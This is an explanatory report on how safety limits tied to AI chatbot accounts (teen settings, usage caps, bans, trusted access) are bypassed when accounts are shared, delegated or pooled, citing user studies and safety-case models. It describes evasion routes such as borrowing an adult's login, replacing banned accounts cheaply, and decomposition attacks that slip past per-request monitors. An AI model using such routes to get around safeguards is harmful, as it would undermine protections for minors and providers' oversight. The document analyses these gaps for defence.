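# Shared and delegated AI accounts and the safety limits they bypass

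## Limits attached to accounts and how access passes to other people

Companies that run AI chatbots apply many of their safety limits to accounts rather than to each person or request. A teenager's account gets stricter content settings than an adult's, a parent can schedule hours when the chatbot will not open, and a company can close the account of someone who writes violent threats. These account-level limits work only while the person typing is the person the account describes.

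A family might share a tablet that stays signed in to the mother's account with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. She has proved that she is an adult by submitting an identity document to OpenAI's age check. Her 13-year-old son uses the tablet to get help with an essay, and later to ask about things he would rather not raise with his parents. OpenAI's system treats his questions as hers, so he gets the adult version of the service without anyone lying about their age or stealing a password. With his own account and real birth date, he would get the teenage version.

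The mother in this example is the account holder, the person or organisation whose name is on the account. The son is the actual user, the person giving instructions at a given moment. Leakage occurs when a restricted person gets service under looser limits meant for someone else, as the son does here.

### The main limits on accounts

Teen settings are the limit that matters most to this family. OpenAI launched its current version, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically puts an account into the teen experience if the holder gives an age between 13 and 17, or if its age prediction software estimates that the holder is under 18. This estimate can override the birth date given at sign-up. An adult whom the software misjudges can use age verification, which checks an identity document or a face image.

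In the teen experience, ChatGPT is more cautious about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The Reduce sensitive content setting controls much of this, and according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the teenager cannot turn it off. OpenAI's rules for under-18s also tell the model not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Study Mode uses questions to guide pupils through problems, a reminder appears when a teenager seems to want a finished assignment, and the service suggests breaks during long sessions.

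Parental controls are a separate layer that starts only when a parent and a teenager link their accounts, which requires one to accept the other's invitation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists what the parent can manage, including voice conversations, image generation, saved memories and the browser that ChatGPT uses to visit websites. The parent can also set quiet hours, which block all of the teenager's access at chosen times. Quiet hours are off by default, while most other features start switched on. The parent cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI sends notices in a limited set of cases, such as a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating. Either side can end the link at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

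All of this applies only to the teenager's own account. Quiet hours starting at 10 p.m. would lock the son out of his account, but his mother's would stay open on the tablet.

Usage caps restrict how long or how much someone may use a service. In a statement reported by Fortune (2025), Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, with the allowance shrinking over the following weeks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that from 25 November 2025 the company barred them from open-ended chat, leaving only other features such as making videos and stories. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Meta agreed, in an August 2026 settlement with 48 US states, to limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and to block them from midnight to 6 a.m. OpenAI's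 *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes more frequent break reminders and quiet hours for teenagers, but no daily allowance.

If a provider counts minutes by account, two sisters who share a login split the two hours between them, and a child with free use of a parent's login never runs into the cap. Meta acknowledged a related weakness in *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026), which urged its rivals to adopt the same measures because teenagers who run into restrictions on one app move to another. A teenager with access to a parent's login can also avoid the restrictions without leaving the app.

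OpenAI also uses a blunter limit, closing accounts that break its rules on violent threats. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company announced it would tell a linked parent when it closes a teenager's account for this reason. OpenAI has since begun to add notices for temporary suspensions. The notice may do more than the ban itself, because a banned teenager can still use a brother's account, and a parent who knows about the ban can stop that.

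Providers also restrict accounts by country. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both publish lists of the places they serve. A country's laws can affect age limits too. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in Australia, where the law sets a minimum age for social media.

Providers withhold the capabilities of some restricted models from ordinary accounts and open them to people or organisations they have vetted, an arrangement companies call trusted access. One example is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals. The approval is attached to the account, so anyone who borrows the account also gets the restricted access.

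### Safeguards that act on every request

Request-level safeguards apply whoever has signed in. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on serious violence, and run filters over the messages from every account. Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots*, a Lifehacker comparison, reports that ChatGPT adds teen protections to the safeguards that limit conversations about physical harm and illegal activity for everybody, and that Google's chatbot Gemini has the same two tiers. When the son uses his mother's account, he loses the teen protections, but the safeguards for everybody still apply.

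Inside a product, account-level limits can be harder to tell apart from request-level safeguards. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects to belong to teenagers. It is not a separate app or model. A classifier is software that sorts text into categories, for instance to flag a message about self-harm. It looks like a request-level safeguard because it examines messages one at a time, but if it runs only on teen accounts, a message from the mother's account never reaches it. If a product would treat the same words differently in two accounts, the safeguard responsible is an account-level limit, wherever in the system it runs.

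A borrowed login removes much more protection on some services than on others, because companies divide safeguards between the two levels differently. Apple gives teenagers and adults essentially the same safeguards in Siri AI, according to Nield, so in most cases a child on a parent's account would notice little change. Anthropic lets only adults register for Claude, so a 13-year-old who uses a parent's login bypasses the age limit entirely. ChatGPT falls between these two.

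When people use a chatbot without signing in, there is no account to attach a limit to. OpenAI applies its under-18 limits to these users by default, while at least one large competitor applies only its general safeguards. OpenAI's choice restricts adults somewhat, but it is a sensible default when the company doesn't know who is using the chatbot. A company could do the same for a device that it has reason to think a family shares.

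### Why providers choose the account

An account contains information that a single message lacks. It has the birth date the holder gave at sign-up and often a payment method, which links it to someone able to pay and lets the provider sell larger or smaller allowances. It also builds up a history. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals used to estimate age, including general conversation topics, the times of day someone uses the service, and how long the account has existed. One question about fractions could come from a child, a parent or a teacher, but months of such questions at four in the afternoon on school days are better evidence of the user's age.

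An account also lets the provider act after it has answered a message. It can suspend the login, and the holder then loses their conversation history and perhaps a paid subscription. It can also send notices to the address on file and, if a parent has linked the account, notify the parent.

Providers could instead check the person at the start of every session. OpenAI's age verification runs through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and which deletes the images within seven days. But few people would put up with this every session, and the provider would be asking a great many adults for face images to find a smaller number of children. One check per account is a reasonable compromise if only one person uses the account.

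After someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. This makes sense for adults, who should not have to keep proving their age after showing a passport. Some also verify because they do not want software guessing their age. But when the mother verifies with her passport, she also turns off the one tool that might have detected a change in who was typing on the family tablet.

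OpenAI says that the administrator of a ChatGPT workspace, which groups the accounts of a company or school, can set content safeguards that members cannot change. These apply to the whole group, so a child who borrows a classmate's school login is still subject to the school's settings. Families have no close equivalent, because a parental link covers only the teenager's account, not the parent's.

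### Sharing, delegation and pooling

Access passes from an account holder to other people in several ways, and the method affects who knows about it and who could stop it.

Account sharing means several people using one login. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared AI accounts and interviewed 36 sharers. Because everyone in the sample already shared accounts, the study describes how people share but cannot show how many do. One interviewee had typed the password into their husband's phone. The researchers also found organisations that had bought a single subscription to save money and given the login to groups ranging from a team of five to a department of thirty. Some issued written rules about sharing, but these had little effect on daily use. One team leader said they kept an eye on the account but could not control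 what people did with it.

Delegated access means that an account holder lets another person or a software agent act with the holder's permissions, usually to do the holder's own work. A father might ask his teenage daughter to plan the family holiday from his account. A company with approval to use a restricted security model might let an outside contractor run tests under that approval. An employee who connects a software agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to a work account has also delegated access, and the agent may continue to act on the account after the employee has gone home. Sharing and delegation can happen through the same password. If the daughter finishes the holiday plan and then asks a question for herself, she has moved from delegated use to sharing, but nothing changes in the provider's records.

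Pooled access means serving many people through one account or key, or through a stock of accounts run by one operator. A key is a code that lets a program send requests to a provider's model. A company that builds an internal assistant for its staff may route everyone's questions through one key, and a household can buy into a pool. Song and colleagues interviewed some people who paid an intermediary that put strangers together on one subscription, usually three to six at a time, and sent each of them the login details. A reseller is an intermediary that sells access through accounts or keys it controls. A pool may look like one busy customer in the provider's records unless the operator attaches an end-user identifier, a code that identifies which person made each request.

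Members of a pool know less about each other than a family does. The mother could work out in a minute who had used her tablet, but in a pool of strangers, nobody may know whether a member is 13. There is no parent to notice, and the company selling the places has little reason to ask.

### Ordinary reasons for sharing

Most of the reasons people give for sharing an account have nothing to do with safety limits. Song and colleagues list convenience, trust, collaboration and money, drawing on earlier research into other services, and give examples from their own interviews. One owner offered to share an account after a friend described the $20 monthly fee as a burden. Another found the most expensive plan wasteful for one person but good value for several. In a study of streaming accounts, *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), some owners gave friends and relatives their passwords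 out of generosity, often after a conversation about a programme, while others split the bill for subscriptions that would have cost one person more than $50 a month. Many people have carried the habit over to chatbots, which, unlike a film catalogue, respond to whoever is typing. OpenAI's terms prohibit account sharing, but that seems to matter little to couples who are used to sharing.

Sharing can also be the only practical way to get online. OpenAI has cited a finding that 62 per cent of Indian teenagers use shared devices, and has acknowledged that this undermines safety tools that assume one private user, as NDTV reported in February 2026. The figure comes from the RATI Foundation, an Indian non-profit. For a recent edition of its report, the foundation surveyed 1,277 teenagers in wealthy urban, poor urban and poor rural settings, according to BOOM's *The Internet Isn't Built For India's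 Teens*. A shared phone does not prove a shared chatbot account, since a family can sign in and out, but with so many teenagers sharing devices, the case of the tablet is far from unusual.

Supervision is the most awkward motive for sharing, because a careful parent may cause the leakage. Alzahrani and Sharma (2026), in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, interviewed eight young people, thirteen parents and ten teachers in Saudi Arabia. One child told them, "I use my mom's account." A seven-year-old shared ChatGPT with her mother, brother and sister. One mother learned from conversations on a shared account that other children were bullying her child. OpenAI's parental controls would not have shown her those conversations. A parent who wants to read what a child writes therefore has a reason to share a login, but if the login is an adult's, the child loses the teen settings. Another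 child in the study was uneasy about parents reading the history, so monitoring may also push children to ask their questions elsewhere. Eight children are too few to show how often any of this happens.

Sharing bypasses safety limits when everybody uses the less restricted person's account. If the whole family used an account registered to the son, the teen settings would stay on, and the mother would get cautious answers and homework reminders. But people have the most reason to share the less restricted account, since it is generally the one with the paid subscription.

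Other ways around an account-level limit are easy to confuse with sharing. A person can open an account with a false age, take over someone else's login without permission, or start a second account after a ban. A provider can at least look for these cases by checking documents, watching for unfamiliar devices, or comparing a new account with a closed one.

When testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute registered as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13, their accounts never moved to the teen experience. That result concerns a teenager who gives a false age at sign-up, which a stricter check might have caught. It does not necessarily apply to the family tablet, where the mother's registration is accurate and the same check would only confirm that she is an adult.

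## Why a limit on an account may not bind the person using it

OpenAI's information about the mother with the family tablet is correct, but the teen settings don't apply to her son because OpenAI has evidence only about the account, not about who is holding the tablet.

### What a provider learns from a login

When someone enters a password, the provider learns that they know it. If they also enter a code sent to a phone, the provider learns that they can read messages on that phone. If a tablet stays signed in, the provider knows only that somebody entered the password on it at some point. In each case, the provider assumes that the person using the account is its holder. This is usually right, but it is wrong when someone else uses the holder's password or picks up the tablet from the kitchen table.

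An age check gives better evidence, but only about one moment. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), adults whom the software has wrongly placed in the teen experience can restore full access with a selfie. If the mother took hers in January, OpenAI knows that an adult controlled the account then, but the selfie is no evidence of who is typing in June. For that, OpenAI would need something from the June session, such as another selfie or clues in the messages.

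The model has even less information than the company about who is using an account. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a "single-user assumption" behind most AI assistants. Standard chat formats label everything people type as "user", so the model gets no signal when one person hands the tablet to another. Some of the studies found that assistants in homes and cars attached one person's history to another person and personalised answers wrongly. The research is young, and about half of the studies are preprints. Only eight of the 118 risks counted in the review arose in shared accounts, shared conversations or customised assistants, so most of the evidence on mistaken identity comes from group chats, workplaces and voice assistants.

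### Illustrations: mixed signals, caps and bans

The figures in these examples are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that age prediction software gives each session a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the user is to be a minor, then averages the scores for the account. An adult's sessions score 0.1 and a child's sessions score 0.9. If the child accounts for 20 per cent of the sessions, the average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, the account keeps its adult settings unless the child accounts for at least half of all sessions. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would flag this account, but it would also flag the account of a primary school teacher who lives alone and whose sessions average 0.3.

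The average score of 0.26 doesn't describe anyone in the family, because four sessions in five look like an adult's and the fifth looks like a child's. A provider that scored sessions separately could notice the difference and apply teen settings to some of them, although one short session is much weaker evidence than months of use. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company's model combines behavioural and account-level signals. OpenAI does not give the formula, so the real system may do better or worse than a simple average.

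A cap on an account can be too loose or too strict for the people using it, depending on how they divide up the accounts. If a service allows two hours a day on each account and a home has four accounts, one person who can use all of them has eight hours, so a time limit meant to protect a teenager fails. If four people instead share one account with a cap of 100 messages, they get 25 each on average, and if one of them uses it heavily, the others may get far fewer. The cap then restricts people whom nobody meant to restrict.

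Bans have a similar problem. Suppose 20 people at a small company send requests through one key, and one of them asks for help with fraud. If the provider suspends the key, it cuts off the 19 others, who did nothing wrong. Sharing also makes the misuse harder to spot. If the fraudster sends 5 per cent of the requests and 10 per cent of his are suspicious, only 0.5 per cent of the key's traffic is suspicious, compared with 10 per cent if he had his own account. If each request carried an end-user identifier, the provider could see that the suspicious requests came from one person and ask the company to block only him.

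### A formula for leakage

A simple product shows what determines the size of the problem:

leakage = s × r × m

Here s is the share of restricted people who have access to a looser account, r is the share of those people who use it for restricted content, and m is the share of that use that no other safeguard stops. Take 1,000 teenagers, again with invented figures. If 300 can use an adult's account, s is 0.3. If 60 of those 300 use it for content the teen settings would block, r is 0.2. If the safeguards that apply to every account stop half of those requests, m is 0.5, and leakage is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

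A survey of a representative sample of restricted people could measure s. Song and colleagues' sample cannot, because it consists of people who already share, and the Indian figure on shared devices measures only the opportunity. For people a provider has banned, s is the proportion who can use someone else's account, and a random sample of them would be hard to find.

The hardest term to measure is r. Teenagers have good reasons to leave things out when an interviewer asks what they did on a parent's login. Provider logs record the requests made from an account but not who made them. The best evidence would probably come from households that agree to share their logs and mark who wrote each message, but such families may not be typical, and a child who knows about the study may behave better than usual. Researchers also need to measure r among people who already have access. A child who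 happens to pick up the family tablet probably has a lower r than one who went looking for an adult login.

Product tests can measure m fairly directly. A tester sends the same requests from a teen account and an adult account and compares the answers. The result holds only for that version of the product, and it depends on whether the testers' requests resemble those children send.

Restricted matter varies by service. On Claude, which is for adults only, even a 13-year-old's homework question counts, so r includes every child who uses the account. Where teenagers and adults get nearly the same safeguards, as with Siri AI, there is little restricted matter for a teenager to reach through an adult's account.

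The formula is easy to misuse. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction. Multiplying a survey from one country by a product test from another gives a number that describes neither country. The formula also counts every restricted answer equally, whether it is a slightly gory story or something that worsens an eating disorder. The formula is most useful for comparing measures. A face check at each login would mainly reduce s, a conversation between parent and child might reduce r, and a cautious default on family devices would reduce m.

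### What cryptographers learned about lending

Long before chatbots, cryptographers faced the problem of people lending their anonymous credentials, which are digital proofs that let someone show, for instance, that they are over 18 without revealing who they are. A chatbot account is not anonymous in this way, but both have the same weakness, since anyone who holds the secret can use them.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya distinguished two kinds of cheating in their 2001 paper *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*. In the first, two people combine their credentials to obtain something neither could get alone, which the mathematics of the basic system prevents. In the second, a holder gives a friend the secret numbers behind one credential. They wrote that this lending "is still possible" in the basic system and that the friend would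 gain nothing else of value from it, so the holder has little reason to refuse.

Their all-or-nothing scheme discourages lending by making anyone who lends one credential lend them all. Each user has one master secret. When registering with an organisation, the user must hand over their secrets for that organisation in encrypted form, with a proof that the master secret will decrypt them. The organisation then publishes the encrypted version. To lend any one credential, the user must give a friend the master secret, which lets the friend decrypt the public records and use all the user's credentials. The extra protection requires more computation. Registering takes about 200 of the system's heavy calculations, compared with about 22 for showing a credential.

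An earlier proposal by Lysyanskaya et al. relied on a secret from outside the system. Each user first registers a master key under their real name, and anyone who learns its secret part can act as the user elsewhere. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya give the example of a key to the user's bank account. They proposed the all-or-nothing version because such a valuable key does not always exist, though an organisation could use both.

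These schemes make people reluctant to lend but do not stop anyone who is willing. Pape concluded in *A Survey on Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials* (2009) that it may be hard to find a secret valuable enough to deter sharing with close family. For example, a parent who sends a child to buy alcohol trusts the child with the credential and everything attached to it. A user can also cancel the master key after lending it, which limits the damage and so weakens the deterrent. The schemes have also proved hard to put into practice. According to *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), Hyperledger AnonCreds, a credential system in real use, does not properly achieve the all-or-nothing property.

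Chatbot accounts have a weak, unintended form of all-or-nothing lending. If the mother gives her login to a colleague, he can read all her conversations, including the ones about her health, and this may well stop her from sharing it. It does much less to stop her from sharing with her son, who lives with her, and it does nothing to stop strangers from sharing an account that never held anyone's private history.

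#### Binding to a device

Engineers can also keep the secret inside a chip, so that the owner can use the credential but cannot copy it and send the same login to 50 people. Hardware passkeys do this for ordinary logins. But *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025), a review of anonymous credentials, points out that the owner can still lend the device to a family member or friend. Binding the login to the family tablet would not stop the son from using the account, because he is using the right device.

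#### Binding to a body

A fingerprint or face is harder to lend than a cryptographic key. *Anonymous Credentials with Biometrically-Enforced Non-Transferability* (More, 2004) describes work by More and Russell Impagliazzo, who observed that credentials based on cryptography alone are "inherently transferable" because a user can give a friend a copy of the key. Their design therefore added tamper-resistant hardware and biometric data, while keeping the user anonymous.

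In 2009 Blanton and Hudelson, in *Biometric-Based Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials*, tried to reduce how much trust such hardware requires. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so their system corrects small differences to produce the same secret number each time. Instead of storing this number, the device calculates it from a new scan at every use and then erases the scan. A thief who extracts everything from the device cannot log in or reconstruct the fingerprint. The scheme depends on the assumption that the device takes a new scan each time.

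Even a perfect reading proves only that the right person was present when the device took it. The mother can put her finger on the sensor and then hand the tablet to her son. Pape describes a remote version, in which a willing owner completes the check for somebody else. One countermeasure is to isolate users from other people during the check, which is possible at an exam centre but impractical at home. Another is to time the responses, which can expose a helper who is far away but not one sitting beside the user. Pape also found that people can fool biometric sensors more easily when no one is watching, as is the case at home.

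Designers of current biometric systems still have to decide when to repeat a check. World ID, which issues credentials after scanning a person's iris, also has a face check that runs on the user's phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design for repeat checks that would match faces inside a protected cloud server, and a companion draft that would tie the signed result to the user's credential and the service requesting the check. This links a person to a login much more closely than a password does. But a chatbot conversation can last an hour, and a check at the start doesn't show who is using the account fifty minutes later. Only repeated checks during the conversation would close most of that gap.

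### How much a ban costs a misuser

An imperfect ban can still be useful if it slows misuse enough that some people give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The paper's example is a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team, testers who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long each tester takes to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests.

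The developer measures the effect of bans separately. If it closed the testers' accounts, they would spend much of their time getting new ones instead of testing the model. So the testers keep their accounts, and each time the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks that a banned person would face. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers cannot try.

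The model then converts time into risk. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a person could make per day with no safeguards, and E(r) the total extra time that safeguards add to r requests. The central equation is:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here p_before(t) is the person's chance of success after time t without safeguards, and p_after(t) is the chance with them. Suppose someone needs 100 requests and makes five a day, which takes 20 days. If refusals and bans add 30 days, they have the same chance of success on day 50 that they would have had on day 20. The developer combines this with experts' estimates of how long people keep trying, how many try each year and how much harm a success causes. It then subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never released the assistant, which gives the risk that the assistant adds.

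Borrowed accounts matter because they reduce E(r). Suppose a persistent misuser is banned five times and each replacement account takes 20 hours to obtain, adding 100 hours in total. If a brother lends his account, one of those replacements takes only a few minutes, and the misuser skips the identity check because the brother has already passed it. A red team of hired strangers could easily miss this shortcut. The developer would also need to know how many banned people have a willing lender, which is s in the leakage formula.

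Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain parameters, and they say that such a safety case is difficult to make where a few requests can cause serious harm. The model therefore suits projects that take weeks or months, and is of little use to a parent concerned about a distressing roleplay that lasts one evening.

The cost of a new account may also be lower than a provider thinks. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, examined systems that require something costly, such as a phone number, before they accept each account. If one number can support several accounts, a person who wants many of them does not pay the full price for each. Let K be the price of the shared resource, m the number of accounts it supports (unrelated to the m in the leakage formula), and c the cost that every account incurs separately. A provider that assumes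 one resource per account overestimates the cost by a factor of up to:

(K + c) / (K/m + c)

If a phone number costs $10 and supports five accounts, and each account costs another $1, the real cost is $3 per account. A provider that assumes each account needs its own number would estimate $11, about 3.7 times the real cost. Maleki and colleagues found factors between 1.6 and 4.3 using prices for phone-verified accounts from 2013 and 2014. When they replaced one of the old prices with figures from 2024 and 2025, the range was 1.2 to 4.3. They stress that these results illustrate the model and do not measure what an attack costs today.

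The model compares accounts held at the same time, so it does not directly give the price of replacing a banned account. It does show that a person with spare capacity pays only c for another account, which in the example is $1 instead of $11. Raising the price of phone numbers is a poor remedy, since an honest customer with one account pays the whole increase while someone with many accounts spreads it across them. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better and costs the customer with one account nothing. The limit falls on people with a legitimate reason to put several accounts on one number, a burden that Maleki and colleagues did not model. A strict limit could push families, for example, back towards sharing one login.

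### Whether request-level safeguards make this unimportant

One could reply that this matters little if the model refuses dangerous requests from everybody, because a borrowed account then gives the borrower nothing dangerous. In the formula, m is then close to zero, so it matters little how large s and r are.

This is a good argument about the most dangerous requests. It is also a reason for companies to apply their strongest protections to every request rather than to accounts, since protections on requests still work however many people share an account.

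The argument is much weaker for the limits that most families care about. Romantic roleplay is acceptable for an adult but not for a 13-year-old, and a classifier that reads only the message cannot distinguish them, since both may send the same words. Request-level safeguards are even less able to enforce time limits. No single message sent in the third hour is a problem in itself, so a provider needs to know how long this particular person has been chatting.

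The argument also fails for trusted access, since anyone who borrows an approved account escapes some of the refusals that it relies on.

Some serious misuse also escapes checks on single requests, because a harmful project can be split into many requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that safeguards that checked one request at a time often missed such projects. Monitoring a user's requests together showed promise, but this defence assumed that each user had a stable account or identifier. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proved that when a service cannot link the accounts one person uses, and that person can keep retrying, no monitor of requests alone can reliably stop such misuse without also blocking many innocent users.

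Sharing an account can also make harmless users look dangerous. If a nurse, a chemistry student and a crime novelist use one login, a monitor that analyzes their requests together may flag them as coming from one worrying person. The provider might then ban all three. As monitoring across requests improves, it therefore becomes more important to know whether an account represents one person.

A provider could prevent most leakage by giving every adult the teen settings, since a borrowed account would then be at least as restricted as the child's own. But millions of adults would lose services that the company considers suitable for them. OpenAI introduced age prediction partly to avoid this, saying it wants to "treat adults like adults". Providers with the same aim have to keep some limits that depend on who the user is, and they currently apply those limits mostly to accounts.

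## Surveys and interviews on shared AI accounts

Providers cannot see who is using a shared account, and few researchers have asked the people who share one. The review by Chen and colleagues cites only two studies of several people using one login. Judging by their findings, these appear to be a survey of adults in South Korea and a set of interviews with American families. There is also a study of children, parents and teachers in Saudi Arabia. All three give much better evidence of how and why people share AI accounts than of how many do.

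### Who shares with whom

Song and colleagues used snowball recruitment to find people who share AI accounts, starting with their own contacts in South Korea and relying on respondents to pass the survey on. They also posted it on social media and in online university communities. They received 267 responses and removed 12 from minors, nine from people who did not share an account and two that lacked consent. The paper gives the final number as 245, although these exclusions leave 244. Respondents were 34 years old on average, and three-quarters mainly used ChatGPT.

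Of the respondents, 45 per cent shared accounts with family, 26 per cent with friends, 23 per cent with coworkers and 8 per cent (20 people) with strangers. Respondents could name several groups, but 89 per cent named only one.

The number of people on an account ranged from two to 20 and averaged 2.91. Respondents seem to have counted themselves, since nobody gave an answer below two. About a fifth of respondents did not know how many people were using their account. Some interviewees reported lending the login to outsiders, which can add users without everyone in the group knowing.

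The 45 per cent figure for sharing with family applies to people who share accounts, not to all ChatGPT users. If five in every 100 users share an account, about two in every 100 share with family. If 40 in every 100 share an account, 18 share with family. Snowball recruitment distorts the results because people tend to pass a survey to others like themselves. The researchers describe the sample as exploratory.

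The study removed minors, the people whom age limits protect. A few interviewees talked about a child or a younger sibling, but no child spoke for themselves. The study therefore has more information about adults who lend accounts to children than about the children.

### Four kinds of arrangement

Song and colleagues sorted the arrangements into four types, based on whether the person or organisation paying for the subscription also uses it and whether the members split the cost. In the two types they call "ownerless", the account still has a holder, such as an employer or an intermediary, but the holder does not use it.

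| Type | Does the holder use the account? | Who pays? | Typical group | Who keeps an eye on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned-casual | Yes | The holder | Two to four relatives or friends | The holder |
| Ownerless-casual | No | Usually an employer | A team or department, from five to 30 people | A manager, loosely |
| Owned-split | Yes | The members together | Friends, colleagues or acquaintances | The holder, often through a group chat |
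| Ownerless-split | No | The members, through an intermediary | Three to six strangers | Nobody in the group |

Of the 120 survey respondents who owned the account, 64 per cent let others use it without splitting the fee, and almost all of these owners paid the full price themselves.

The four types differ in how likely anyone is to notice a restricted person on the account. When a holder shares casually with relatives, the holder knows everyone on the account and can change the password without asking anyone. One owner said that paying the full fee gave them the right to delete anything. Others were much less willing to use their control over the account. One had considered changing the password but kept quiet for fear of an argument.

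The workplaces' written rules typically banned access by outsiders and discouraged staff from entering sensitive information, but managers mostly stepped in only when there was a conflict or too much traffic. One employee described a better arrangement, in which the workplace kept the login inside a system that everyone signed into and that recorded activity across teams. This gives a company some chance of working out who did what, even though the provider sees only one account.

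Members who split the cost keep in closer touch, but mainly about money. One person joined a group after seeing a post on a university community board, then transferred about $4 a month when the owner announced the bill. The owner of such an account knows who has paid, but may not know who is typing or how old they are.

Oversight is weakest when strangers buy places in a shared account through an intermediary. They have no way to talk to each other, so newcomers learn the customs by looking at what is already in the account. One made a project folder because the others had. The survey found few people in this position, but the researchers' contacts and university boards were also least likely to reach them.

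Alzahrani and Sharma found more of this trade on social media. Between April and June 2025 they collected 736 Reddit posts and 1,262 X posts in which people in Saudi Arabia discussed AI tools. Some users wrote that they had bought places on shared ChatGPT accounts to save money, having found them through advertisements on X and online shops. One buyer had opened the chat history and found a girl's photographs and medical information, and thought she probably did not know that anyone else was subscribed. These posts show that the practice exists but not how common it is, because people with a bad experience have more reason to write about it and the researchers could not check who the writers were.

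### What sharers see of each other

People who share a chatbot account can see what others asked, how they phrased it and sometimes what was upsetting them, whereas a shared streaming account shows what others watched. Privacy was therefore the main concern in the rules that Korean sharers described. Of the 91 passages about rules that the researchers coded, 63 per cent concerned privacy, such as not opening other people's chats. Another 24 per cent were about leaving other people's work alone, and 13 per cent were about fair access, such as not using up a monthly allowance.

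Of the 36 interviewees, 30 admitted that they had broken the privacy rule by looking at other people's conversations. Some had clicked by accident, but others were curious, wanted to learn how a co-user wrote prompts, or were checking whether someone else was using the account. The rules were often vague. A married couple who shared an account gave opposite answers when the researchers asked them separately. One thought looking was fine, and the other thought spouses should respect each other's privacy.

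This matters for safety limits because people behave differently when they expect someone to look at their conversations. Interviewees wrote more politely, left out personal details and deleted conversations. Some opened free accounts of their own for private questions. If a teenager on a parent's account behaves the same way, they may avoid the restricted topics that the account allows, and sharing would do less harm than the looser settings suggest. They may also take those questions to another service or a personal account. A personal account with their true birth date would put them back under the teen settings, but one with a false birth date would leave them with no one watching.

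Embarrassment probably holds a restricted person back most when they share an account with family, and does little when they share one with strangers. One interviewee turned down a friend's offer to share an account among four people who trusted each other and chose strangers instead, because sharing with people they knew made them self-conscious and being anonymous made it easier to write freely.

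All of this evidence comes from adults describing their own behaviour, and people tend to under-report snooping, so more than 30 of the 36 participants may have looked at other people's chats. The researchers recruited 16 of the 36 by referral and chose the other 20 from survey respondents to cover different types of sharing, so the proportion can't be generalised to everyone who shares an account. But it is high enough to show that snooping is an ordinary part of sharing one.

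### Parents who share in order to supervise

Researchers who study families can classify a child's use of AI on the family tablet as supervised, while an engineer studying account-level limits might record the same use as a failure. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of posts about AI companions in Reddit groups for parents and teenagers, counted parents as supervising if they checked a child's account or chat log, or allowed access only on a shared device.

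Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) used a similar definition in *Exploring Families’ Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, for which they interviewed 12 American families over Zoom. They advertised on social media and email lists and accepted only families where a parent had shared a ChatGPT account with a child aged 8 to 18. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes and covered how the family shared the account, what had caused conflict and what the parents worried about. Ten of the 14 children were between 8 and 12, below ChatGPT's minimum age of 13, so they could not have opened their own accounts without giving a false age.

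The researchers rated each family on how much control the parents kept, how much the family trusted ChatGPT and how often parent and child used it together. They arrived at six profiles.

| Profile | Families | Control | Trust | Use together | What the parents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 1 | High | Low | Medium | Set rules about which programs to use and kept real personal details out |
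| Cautious | 1 | High | High | Low | Checked the child's conversations afterwards |
| Hands-on | 1 | High | Medium | Medium | Screened questions before or after the children sent them |
| Use together | 3 | High | Medium | High | Required permission and usually sat with the child |
| Trusting | 4 | Medium | High | Medium | Relied partly on ChatGPT's own limits and the child's good sense |
| Independent | 2 | Low | Medium | Low | Set no rules for ChatGPT |

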